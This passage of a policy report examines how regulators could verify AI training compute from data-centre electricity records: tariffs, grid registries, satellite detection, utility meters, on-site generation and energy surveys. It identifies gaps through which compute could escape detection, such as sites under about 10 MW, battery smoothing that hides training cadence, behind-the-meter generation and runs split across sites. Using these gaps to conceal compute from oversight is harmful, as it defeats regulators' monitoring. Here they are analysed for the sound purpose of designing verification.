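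A large-load tariff is a set of rates and conditions that a state regulator approves for all very large customers of a utility. The usual conditions are a long contract, collateral and a minimum bill that the customer pays even if it uses less power than it reserved. A Kansas rate plan requires large loads to make minimum payments towards transmission. In Ohio, a tariff approved in July 2025 requires new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the energy they sign up for. AEP Ohio reported that requests from data centres then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

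If the Ohio figures are typical, more than half of the megawatts in a queue with few controls may be speculative. A minimum bill also makes the remaining numbers more believable, since a customer that reserves 300 MW but needs only 100 MW will pay for the difference. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that such measures are spreading, though public opposition to data centres, changing state policies and the way utilities earn their profits complicate them.

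The grid operators now propose similar terms for transmission. New England's operator would charge an exit fee. Under SPP's proposal, other customers would share at most $500,000 per megawatt of a connection's upgrade costs, or $25 million in total, whichever is lower. The $25 million limit applies above 50 MW, so a 500 MW site would get no more shared funding than a 50 MW site and would have to cover the rest itself. Speculative applications would become most expensive for the largest projects, which a verifier most wants to count correctly.

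### What power purchase agreements show

Power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy electricity from a generator, are a poor way to find data centres, even though many are public. Technology companies often announce them, and American wholesale sellers list their contracts in quarterly reports to FERC.

The main reason is that many PPAs are purely financial. The generator sells its electricity into its local market, and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. If the agreed price is $40 per MWh and the market price is $30, the buyer pays the generator $10 per MWh. If the market price is $50, the generator pays the buyer $10 per MWh. The buyer receives no electricity under the contract, and its data centres still buy power from their own utilities. The plant can be a thousand miles from the buyer's nearest data centre.

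One contract can also cover many sites. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about 835 MW, for 20 years. Microsoft said the purchase was meant to match the consumption of its data centres across the PJM grid region. The contract is therefore evidence that Microsoft expected to use a lot of power in that region, but not that it planned a single 835 MW data centre.

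The megawatts in a power purchase agreement (PPA) describe the power plant's rated output, which it rarely sustains all year. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its rated output would need a rating of 400 MW to match the annual consumption of a data centre that draws a steady 100 MW. A verifier who took 400 MW as the data centre's size would overestimate it by a factor of four.

A physical PPA with a plant next to the data center is better evidence, because the plant's location and output then provide information about a particular site. Most other contracts are useful mainly for checking a company's plans. If a developer has bought far more power in one region than its known sites there could use, the verifier has a reason to ask what else it is building.

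### Energisation and PJM's new registry

Once the utility switches on a site's connection, a step called energisation, the site is no longer just a plan, but it may not have reached full size. PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centres start at a much lower demand than they eventually reach. A verifier who looked only at the first months might dismiss a site that will draw several hundred megawatts two years later.

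Until recently, data centres had given PJM very little information about their energy use, according to Kearney's *Une commission américaine approuve le registre des centres de données*, a translated Reuters story. PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) shows past data-centre demand only where the local utility or power supplier provided it.

That began to change on 9 October, when FERC approved a Large Load Registry covering sites of 50 MW or more in PJM's territory, as T&D World reports in *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The registry will hold each site's location, power supply and ramp-up schedule. According to Kearney, it will also include the start date, backup generation and fuel. PJM could start building it on 12 October. In the same decision, FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power to some new data centres first during shortages.

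The registry is the closest thing in the United States to the list a verifier would want. PJM designed it to plan for shortages, and proposed sharing the data with state governments so that they could decide whose power to cut first, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. A state AI regulator might be able to get the data the same way, if state law and PJM's confidentiality rules allowed it. In November PJM also proposed using the registry to set a baseline for each existing site and requiring a new study for any increase above it. This would catch a site that grew after its first connection.

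The US Energy Department has asked for something similar for reasons of cost. PJM plans a special purchase of up to 6.8 GW of new generating capacity to cover a shortfall, and must decide who pays. In a FERC filing on 7 October, the department argued that being able to "continuously track whether a project enters into service", or is delayed, reduced or cancelled, would help charge the customers responsible. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, calls the filing rare, and it appears to be the department's first statement of position at FERC in at least five years.

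The filing does not concern AI safety, and it is a request rather than a rule. But it shows that a federal department and the largest grid operator both want an up-to-date record of which projects are real, and their interest will last as long as people dispute electricity bills. It would be much easier for a compute regulator to use that record than to persuade a legislature to fund a separate one.

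### Finding sites from outside

A verifier without access to the utilities has to assemble the list from public evidence. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project does this by finding candidates in public sources and earlier research, then confirming the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment is the most informative feature in the images, because nearly all the power that chips draw turns into heat that the site must remove.

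Koopmanschap and Barten report that by July 2026 Epoch's project had located facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. Outsiders could find more, because Epoch looked only for sites large and visible enough to verify from public sources.

Epoch has done much better at identifying who owns the chips. It traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. A domestic regulator could do a lot with ownership data alone, because it can order a company to list its sites, but a treaty body facing an uncooperative state has no such power and would need the chips' locations.

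Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It is a very loose one. If the chips were all H100s, a million would be enough for about 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP lasting 90 days each. (A registry of chips would tighten the bound by working from the factories outwards.)

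### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can mostly detect sites of 10 MW or more, which they treat as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. Detection quickly gets much worse below that size.

The evidence for 10 MW is thin. It comes from a single open-source study by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed every site below it. But only four sites were smaller, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the study did not test the classifier on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites might be found with more effort or with an intelligence agency's tools.

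Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere in this range. Large cooling towers and water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they stand out on a small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

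Power records lose their value over the same range, because the number of similar customers grows as the load shrinks.

| Site | Satellite images | Power records | Data centres worldwide at or above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Distinctive cooling | Load stands out, but its purpose does not | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | Looks like a hospital or hotel | Blends in with mid-size businesses | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
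| 0.1 MW | No distinctive feature | Blends in with millions of businesses | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The limit depends on heat, so it stays at about 10 MW while the amount of computing possible below it grows. Based on the earlier figures, 10 MW of H100s could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations in a year at 16 bits, just short of the Californian threshold of 10^26. The same power would run 4,000 Rubin chips, equal to about 16,000 H100s. At 8 bits, they could pass that threshold in about six weeks. Sites well below the limit can already reach the European threshold of 10^25.

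A larger site can go undetected if its operator deliberately conceals it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They warn that this part of their analysis is very uncertain because the abilities of intelligence agencies are mostly secret.

### How many sites a verifier would have to check

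The worldwide counts in the table come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who were 70 percent confident that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. That range was probably too low even then, because their data missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use. Three years of construction have since added more sites. A Harvard-led study in November 2026 estimated that 403 of the largest cloud companies' data centres in the United States used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). That is an average of 23 MW per site.

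A search by power alone would also find cryptocurrency mines and factories. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, and the largest is 500 MW. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, big hospitals and university campuses also run day and night.

The number of sites to check is still manageable at 10 MW. Most smelters and paper mills are easy to recognise from the air or from a business register, and the customer's name on a service agreement would identify many of the other sites. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to tell apart from AI data centres, because they are also buildings full of computers, and a mine's owner can replace its machines with AI chips and keep the same grid connection. The verifier would probably have to visit some mines or ask for more detailed power data.

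The same approach fails at 0.1 MW because a verifier could inspect only a small sample of the candidate sites. To enforce a threshold at that scale, a regulator would have to start from the chips.

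## Measuring a site's electricity at the utility meter and the substation

After finding a large site, a verifier needs to know how much electricity the site uses and how that use varies over time. Several instruments between the transmission line and the chips already record this. Some take a reading every few minutes and others hundreds of times a second, but the fastest ones keep their data for only a few weeks.

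### From the transmission line to the chip

A large data centre usually takes its power from a high-voltage line through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. The utility measures the flow at the substation so the grid's control room can monitor it. The revenue meter, which the utility uses for billing, sits at or near the service delivery point, where the utility's equipment ends and the customer's begins. From there, the site's cables carry the power to each building and then, usually through a backup battery system, to the racks, where power supplies convert it for the chips.

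A meter closer to the chips gives a better measure of computing. Rack meters measure IT power directly, so a verifier who could trust them would not have to estimate PUE. But the operator owns them, and by NVIDIA's figures a 100 MW site full of Rubin chips has about 560 racks. Revenue meters are a better place to start because a site has only a few and the utility normally owns them.

The table lists the main instruments. The figures for telemetry, phasor measurement units and fault recorders come from the rules of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Rules in other regions differ.

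| Instrument | Usual place | Readings | Who sees the data | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval meter | Service delivery point | Usually one every 15 minutes | Utility, customer, grid operator | Depends on the utility and state rules |
| Grid operator telemetry | Substation | One every 10 seconds or faster | Utility and grid operator | Depends on the grid operator |
| Phasor measurement unit | Substation or delivery point | At least 30 a second, continuously | Utility; grid operator on request | 20 days |
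| Fault recorder | Substation or delivery point | At least 960 a second, often only after a fault | Utility; grid operator on request | 20 days, or 10 for older units |
| Power-quality sensor | Delivery point or building feed | Thousands a second, though many store only averages | Whoever installed it | Owner decides |
| Operator's own meters | Building feeds and racks | Every few seconds to every few minutes | Operator | Operator decides |

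A phasor measurement unit records the size and timing of the voltage and current against a GPS clock, and an analyst can calculate power from these. A power-quality sensor measures dips and distortions in the voltage.

### What each time scale shows

A monthly reading gives only the total electricity used. A site that draws 50 MW for 15 days and then shuts down uses 18,000 MWh, the same as a site that draws 25 MW for all 30 days. The total puts the same upper limit on the computing at both sites, but the first has twice the capacity.

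Readings every 15 minutes would distinguish them. The readings show the site's peak power, its load factor (average power divided by peak power), and roughly when a long job started and stopped. A site that peaks at 50 MW and uses 32,400 MWh in 30 days averages 45 MW, so its load factor is 0.9. But a high load factor does not by itself identify training.

Control-room telemetry shows faster changes, such as a sudden drop in power when thousands of chips stop at once. But it is too slow to show the training cadence, the rise and fall in power as the chips compute together and then exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimate that this cycle repeats about once a second, and they found that a meter must take at least two readings a second to detect it.

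Phasor measurement units are easily fast enough. Fault recorders are faster, but ERCOT's rules only require them to store about one second of data around each fault, which might cover a single training cycle.

Data retention is a bigger problem than speed. ERCOT's *Section 6* (2026), the part of its operating guide on monitoring disturbances, requires the owner of a phasor unit to keep each day's data for 20 days, hand over data within seven days of a request from ERCOT, and keep what it supplied for at least three years. A verifier that first asked for data at the end of a 90-day training run could find that the first 70 days had already been deleted. Keeping all 90 days would take little storage, since thirty readings a second come to about 233 million readings, or roughly a gigabyte for each quantity measured.

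### Why grid operators want faster data

Data centres have begun to disturb the grid. When the voltage dips, for example after lightning strikes a line, a data centre's protective equipment may switch it to backup power within a fraction of a second. The grid then has more generation than load, and its frequency rises. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) records many events since October 2022 in which large computing sites dropped off the grid during an ordinary voltage disturbance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2026), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, reports that planning studies had not predicted such losses.

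On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the most serious of its three alert levels. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden load reductions and large oscillations that develop within seconds and leave grid operators little or no time to react.

The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan, own and run the transmission grid. Several would produce data that a verifier could use:

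- Planners should ask each computing site for its minimum and maximum power, the share that goes to IT equipment, and details of its on-site generation.
- Planners should also ask what the site is for, such as AI training, inference (running finished models for users) or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages if it has several uses.
- A switch to a very different use should trigger a new grid study. NERC's example is a cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training site.
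- Transmission owners should install recorders at computing sites, or get access to the customer's, that run continuously at a lower rate and switch to a higher one during disturbances.

The new study would help a verifier notice when a cryptocurrency mine switches to AI chips on its existing connection. The study relies on the operator's declaration of how it uses the electricity, rather than a measurement. Still, the operator gives that declaration to a grid planner for engineering reasons, and a verifier could compare it with what the developer told the AI regulator.

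Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report their progress by 3 August, but the actions themselves are not mandatory, and NERC states that it will not penalise companies that don't take them. NERC gives FERC only an anonymised summary of the responses, so a verifier could not use it to look up a particular site.

Binding rules may follow soon. NERC (2026) told ERCOT's large-load working group in August that FERC had ordered NERC to file one or more reliability standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC is also working to register computing sites. Its draft covers sites of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kilovolts and contain more than 1 MW of IT load. The 20 MW minimum is well below the 50 MW cutoff of PJM's new registry.

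### What Texas requires

ERCOT's binding rules already require transmission companies to update their telemetry and send it to ERCOT at least every ten seconds, according to the rule text in ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2025). The companies must also label the industry of each customer whose peak demand is 25 MW or more. ERCOT treats these labels as confidential customer information, so a verifier would need legal authority to see them. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Protocol Revisions* (2025) lists the rule as taking effect on 15 December 2025.

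ERCOT decided it needed faster data after several power plants unexpectedly tripped or cut their output during disturbances. According to its *TAC Report* (2024), control-room readings every four to ten seconds were not detailed enough to explain what had happened. ERCOT's rules now let it require a phasor unit or fault recorder at any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, and at any location where load has changed abruptly by at least 20 MW after a fault. The local utility must have a fault recorder installed within 18 months, or a phasor unit within two years, unless it can show that installation is infeasible.

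These instruments will not be installed everywhere for some time. ERCOT's *Partial Implementation Details of NOGRR255, High Resolution Data Requirements* (2026) announced that one stage of the rule would begin on 1 August 2026. Facility owners had to have at least half of the required new equipment in place by that date, and the stage lasts until at least August 2028. The 75 MW cutoff is also too high to cover every site that could cross California's threshold.

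Another Texas rule, in force since 1 August, gives ERCOT a further reason to want fast recorders. It requires large computing sites to stay connected through brief voltage dips and, after most dips, to return to at least 90 percent of their earlier power within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Readings taken every ten seconds cannot show whether a site met that deadline. If a site fails to meet the requirements, its owner has 90 days to report the cause, and ERCOT can disconnect a site that poses an imminent risk. Sites already running by 14 November 2025 are exempt unless they later make a big enough change.

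Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large electricity users, opposed the rule. It argued that ERCOT has no authority to impose such standards on retail customers, and asked ERCOT to call them "guidance". The state's utility commission approved the rule anyway. An AI regulator that asked for the same recordings would probably face similar objections, and would have a weaker case because it could not argue that it needed the recordings to keep the grid reliable.

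### On-site generation

Power that a site generates for itself does not pass through the utility's meter. A verifier has to add it back:

site load = grid imports − grid exports + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

If a 100 MW site generates 60 MW itself, the utility's meter shows only 40 MW. Over a year, the unmeasured 60 MW adds up to about 526 GWh, enough for nearly 5 × 10^26 operations on H100s at the efficiency assumed earlier. A verifier who relied only on the utility's meter could miss several training runs above California's threshold.

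More than a quarter of planned data-centre capacity in the United States could have this problem. Michael Thomas, who runs the tracking firm Cleanview, counted 59 data centres, with about 90 GW of announced capacity, that plan to build their own power plants. Some of them intend to connect to the grid later. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* describes an earlier Cleanview analysis that put the share at 30 percent. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the giant data centres proposed in 2025 would rely on the grid alone, leaving about a third with some power of their own.

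Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March the research firm BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of on-site gas generation running at data centres worldwide and 114 GW planned. Almost 90 percent of the planned projects are in the United States. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* expects 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on delays. In New Jersey, for example, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. The gap in utility records is small today but could grow quickly.

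The best remedy is a meter on the output of each generator. Where there is none, a verifier can estimate the output from other records:

- **Fuel.** The gas company meters what it delivers. Gas plants turn roughly 35 to 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so 1,000 MWh of gas could yield anywhere from 350 to 600 MWh. Knowing the type of generator narrows the range a great deal. Diesel deliveries are less useful because a site can store the fuel for months.
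- **Emissions.** Many larger American power plants monitor their exhaust continuously and report hourly data to the Environmental Protection Agency. A plant that sells no power to the grid may not have to.
- **Generator reports.** Air permits often require the owner to log running hours or fuel use. Many power plants also report to federal statistical surveys, though too slowly to catch a training run in progress.

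Any list of a site's generators can go out of date. E&E News reports that developers short of gas turbines have turned to generators on truck trailers and to engines designed for aircraft and cruise ships. A verifier would do better to require an update whenever the equipment changes than to rely on the original permit.

In Texas, when a data centre shares a connection with a power plant, ERCOT's rules require the plant's owner to model the data centre's load separately from the plant's own use. If that load reaches 25 MW, the owner must also state the load's industry. A verifier could therefore learn that a data centre is behind the plant's connection, even if the meter there measures only the net flow.

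### Batteries and load smoothing

Batteries barely affect a site's monthly total, because a battery has to take in the energy it later supplies. They raise the total only by the energy they lose, typically 10 to 15 percent of what passes through them. They can affect the 15-minute data more, by supplying part of the site's demand at its busiest times. If the computers draw 60 MW and a battery supplies 10 MW of it, the revenue meter records 50 MW, and the data understate the site's capacity.

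Batteries can also remove the training cadence. Analysts quoted by S&P Global (2026) list smoothing the "volatile, spiky load profiles of AI training workloads" among the main uses of batteries at data centres. The operator may have good reasons for smoothing its load, since rapid power swings strain its own equipment as well as the grid. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) cites these swings as one reason for writing new connection requirements for large loads.

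Grid engineers want to limit the power swings that verifiers need to detect. NERC and ERCOT are adding instruments that could record the cadence, but connection rules that limited the swings would weaken it at the substation. In their main simulations, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes the signal through unchanged. That assumption would not hold at a site with heavy smoothing, so a steady reading at the substation is poor evidence that nobody is training a model. To see the cadence at such a site, the verifier needs a meter between the battery and the computers.

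### Shared meters and multiple feeds

Many data centres rent space to several companies. The landlord may then be the utility's only customer, so the revenue meter records the tenants' combined electricity use. That total is an upper limit on what any one tenant uses, but if it is above the threshold, the verifier needs figures for each tenant. The landlord often has them because it bills tenants for their power. It also has less reason than an AI developer to understate them, since low readings would cost it money.

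A large campus has the opposite problem, because it may take power through several meters or even several substations. The verifier can add up the energy readings, but not the peaks, because they may occur at different times. Two feeds that each peak at 60 MW could have a combined peak of anywhere from 60 to 120 MW. To find the actual figure, the verifier needs interval data from both feeds on the same clock. It also needs the utility's plans for switching load between lines during an outage, or it might mistake a transfer for new demand.

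ERCOT's definition of a large load covers this case because it combines the demand of all facilities at a single site, however many delivery points they use. The 25 MW labelling rule also includes customers served by several substations. But the definition doesn't combine demand across sites, so a training run split between two cities would appear as two separate loads.

### Whose readings count as evidence

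If a meter's readings are to count as evidence, someone other than the site's operator should own the meter, calibrate it against a recognised standard, and seal it so that opening it leaves a trace. In the United States, the utility already does most of this for billing.

ERCOT's rules for the settlement meters it reads directly are a useful model. ERCOT's *Section 10* (2025) treats meters read by utilities separately, so a data centre with an ordinary retail connection may come under its utility's rules instead. ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) makes whoever installs and controls a meter responsible for calibrating it, unless the parties agree otherwise. Test instruments must be traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the utility must keep test records for at least six years. The utility's inspector tests each meter every year, according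 to ERCOT's *TSP and DSP Testing Requirements for EPS Metering Facilities* (2025). An outside party can ask in writing for notice of upcoming tests, so a verifier could ask to attend.

These meters must be accurate to within 0.15 percent under normal test conditions. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, far less than the uncertainty from PUE or chip type. The 0.15 percent limit covers only the meter. Large sites also need instrument transformers, which reduce the current and voltage to levels the meter can handle, and an error in them would shift every reading. The verifier's seals should therefore cover the transformers and wiring too.

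Fast recorders are less dependable than billing meters. ERCOT found in 2024 that companies often could not supply the data it requested because their recorders were broken or not set to record the right events. Owners must now check at least every 60 days that the data are available, or install an automatic warning. Once they discover a failure, they have 90 days to repair the recorder or send ERCOT a repair plan. An owner could follow these rules and still lose 150 days of data, longer than many training runs. A regulator using the recordings as evidence would need to set a much shorter deadline.

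The utility should also send the readings directly to the verifier, because a copy from the operator would be just another self-report. In Texas, the operator's consent may be enough, because a retail customer can assign access to its meter data to someone else under *16 Tex. Admin. Code § 25.311*. An AI regulator could require operators to give that consent.

Under a treaty, the state that the verifier is checking may own the utility. The utility's meters would then be no more independent than the operator's, so the verifier would have to bring its own. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping a meter onto an input cable, which would let inspectors add one to an existing site and secure it against tampering. Inspectors would still need access to every feed and generator, and a way to learn of new ones.

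## Using mandatory energy reports

A verifier may not have to collect meter readings itself, because many governments already require data centres to report their energy use, or plan to. Governments want these reports mainly for energy planning and climate policy, but an AI regulator could also use them if they covered the right sites, arrived soon enough and could lawfully serve as evidence against the companies that filed them. The table compares the main schemes.

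| Scheme | Who reports | Smallest site covered | Timing | Can an AI regulator use figures for a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Operator | 1 MW of IT capacity | Yearly, for the year before | No, under the proposed confidentiality terms |
| US Form EIA-861 | Utility | No site figures | Yearly | No, although the utility totals are public |
| Texas data-centre audit | Operator | Projects in the governor's audit | Once, in 2026 | Only if the operator agrees to publish |
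| EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 | Operator | 500 kW of IT power | By 15 May, for the year before | Unclear |
| EU AI Act documentation | Model developer | Not based on site size | On request | Yes, but the figures are for a model |

### The American survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has been trying to measure data centres' electricity use for several years. In a pilot study reported in 2021, it surveyed 50 facilities and received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

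EIA's next attempt, in January 2024, was a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. The agency cited the rising price of bitcoin and the strain on the grid in winter. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency must normally publish a proposed survey, take public comments and get approval from the White House budget office. EIA used an emergency procedure to skip the comments. In February, the mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued. They argued that there was no emergency, and that the survey would impose costs they could not recover and expose confidential business information. Within days, a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. EIA settled in March, agreeing to drop the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with the ordinary procedure.

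The case was about procedure and did not change EIA's underlying powers. A 1974 law lets the agency demand records from any business engaged in "major energy consumption". But the settlement makes EIA unlikely to try to rush such data collection again, and the ordinary procedure is slow.

EIA began again in March 2026 with three voluntary pilots, in Texas, Washington state, and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. In its announcement, EIA (2026) counted 196 companies running data centres in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site. A company with ten sites could therefore choose to report on its smallest. The questions cover several quantities a verifier needs, including annual electricity use, PUE, server metrics and on-site generation, according to EIA's April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren (EIA, 2026). To reduce the burden, EIA asked each site only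 some of the questions. In the letter, EIA also promised a second round of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory survey.

On 27 November EIA proposed that survey, Form EIA-872, in a Federal Register notice summarised in Voltgrid News's *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The form would go to every American data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, and EIA estimates that there would be 1,400 respondents. Each would report the previous year's data annually, starting in 2027. The notice does not include the questions or specify whether companies must answer, although EIA promised in its April letter that answering would be mandatory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

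A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).

The 1 MW cutoff is low enough for the current thresholds. Under the earlier assumptions, a site with 1 MW of H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and ten years to perform 10^26. A 1 MW site of Rubin chips working at 8 bits could reach 10^26 in about a year. The survey would therefore cover nearly any single site that could cross California's threshold within a year, though a developer could still split a run among several smaller sites.

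An annual figure is much less useful for detecting a training run promptly, because EIA would receive the data for a run that ended in January 2026 at least 11 months later, when the model might already be on sale. The run would also be hard to distinguish in the annual total. A site drawing a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh in a year, and a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s would account for about 12 percent of that.

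### Why EIA could not share the answers

EIA proposes to collect the data under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA), which lets a federal agency promise respondents that it will use their answers only for statistics. An agency that makes this promise cannot disclose identifiable answers for any other purpose without the respondent's informed consent. The law's definition of "nonstatistical purpose" expressly includes administrative, regulatory and law-enforcement uses that affect a particular respondent, as well as releases under the Freedom of Information Act. An employee who knowingly makes a forbidden disclosure can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

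These terms rule out using Form EIA-872 as evidence in an enforcement case. If a developer told California that it had trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP, but reported on the form enough energy for three runs above that threshold, EIA could not tell the state or even confirm that the two figures disagreed.

CIPSEA binds EIA rather than the companies that report to it, so a state could require developers to hand over copies of the forms they file with EIA. Developers would not have to prepare a second set of figures. However, the state could not check the copies against the originals, so a dishonest developer could give EIA one number and the state another.

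EIA could avoid the problem by collecting some of the data without a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge. CIPSEA allows a statistical agency to collect information for regulatory purposes if it keeps that information separate and notifies the public beforehand. EIA already runs surveys this way. The standard notice on their forms states that EIA must give company-specific data to other federal agencies that request it for official use, and that those agencies may use it for regulation and law enforcement. A short separate schedule covering each site's annual energy, peak demand and IT capacity would be enough for a first check. EIA must decide whether to make the pledge before it collects any data, so anyone who wants this change has a strong reason to ask for it during the comment period.

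Even then, the data would go to federal agencies, whereas the American compute thresholds now in force are state law. To get the data, California would need an agreement with a federal agency or a new act of Congress. Using the data for enforcement might also make reporting less honest. Statistical agencies promise confidentiality because companies answer more fully when their answers can't be used against them. EIA's earlier pilot received only nine responses out of 50, which suggests that data centres are already reluctant to answer.

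A verifier could still use the published statistics. Average PUE by region or type of site would replace some of the assumptions used to convert energy to computing. A regulator could also compare a reliable national total with the sum of the sites it knew about, though it could not tell from a gap of several terawatt-hours where to look.

### Reports from utilities

EIA also collects data from electricity suppliers on Form EIA-861, which its instructions require utilities and other power companies to complete. The data come from the seller of the electricity rather than the company under suspicion, and EIA publishes them by utility. But the form groups sales into broad classes such as residential, commercial and industrial, so data centres are counted with shops and offices, even where they are no longer a small part of the total. Aldern (2026) reports in *Data centers’ electricity use is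 soaring* that the largest cloud companies' data centres account for at least 10 percent of electricity sales in four or more states.

Congress may soon change Form EIA-861. Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill, passed the House by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December and went to President Trump for approval. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which describes the Senate text, says Section 2114 requires new reporting on data-centre load. The section covers sites whose main purpose is computing, including AI training, cloud services and cryptocurrency mining, but not computers that merely support another business. 商傳媒 reports that EIA would have to add computing sites to the form.

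For a compute regulator, this could be more valuable than Form EIA-872, because the operator would not have prepared the figure. Its value would depend on how finely EIA divided the results. If a small rural utility serves a single data centre, its total for computing sites is that data centre's consumption, though EIA might withhold the total because it would reveal one customer's business. A utility in Northern Virginia serves dozens of data centres, so its total would not show how much any one of them consumed.

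NERC is preparing a register of computing sites that would identify who is responsible for each site, but a verifier would still need to get the energy data elsewhere. FERC requires the registration rules by 31 December, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the reliability standards NERC has since proposed would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above.

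### What happened when Texas asked

Two surveys in Texas show that response rates depend heavily on who asks. A state agency asked data-centre companies about their water use, and fewer than a third had responded by June, according to Martinez's *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott then ordered a wider audit of energy and water, which ERCOT carried out with more than 250 questions, and 95 percent of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

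The long questionnaire evidently did not put companies off. A likelier reason for the better response is that data centres need ERCOT's cooperation to connect to the grid. (Texas Senate Bill 6 also gives the state some control over large new connections.)

Companies were far less willing to let others see their answers. ERCOT had promised to publish only combined results, then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to release their individual figures. By 3 December, the developers of six projects had indicated that they might agree. ERCOT attributed the reluctance partly to concern about exact locations and offered to publish only each site's county. It will not publish a list of those that refuse.

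A regulator should not infer much from a refusal, since almost everyone refused. But the Texas figures suggest that an AI regulator would do better with a right to see confidential reports than with a rule that relied on companies to publish them.

### The push for broader reporting

In a March 2026 letter, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked EIA to require yearly reports of each large site's hourly, annual and peak electricity consumption (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also asked for the energy used by AI servers to be reported separately from that used by general cloud computing. Hourly data would help show when a long computing job ran, and the AI figure would exclude much of the other work that an annual total includes. The AI figure would still combine training with running finished models for customers.

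The senators are concerned about electricity bills. Seven technology companies had signed a pledge on 4 March to pay for the power plants and grid equipment they need. The senators wanted data to check that the companies did so, and recommended making it public. In April, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) described EIA's planned survey as a way to hold companies to their commitments. Under CIPSEA, EIA could not use or release one company's answers for that purpose either, so the senators and an AI regulator have the same reason to object to the proposed terms.

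The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require standardised reports that break down a site's energy consumption. Its *Information is Power* (2026) argues that this would help with planning, because grid operators without good data have to make cautious and expensive assumptions. Researchers also have to guess, and ARI notes that their estimates of the energy behind a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. If the reports separated computing from cooling, they would give a verifier IT power directly.

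Several bills in Congress would go part of the way:

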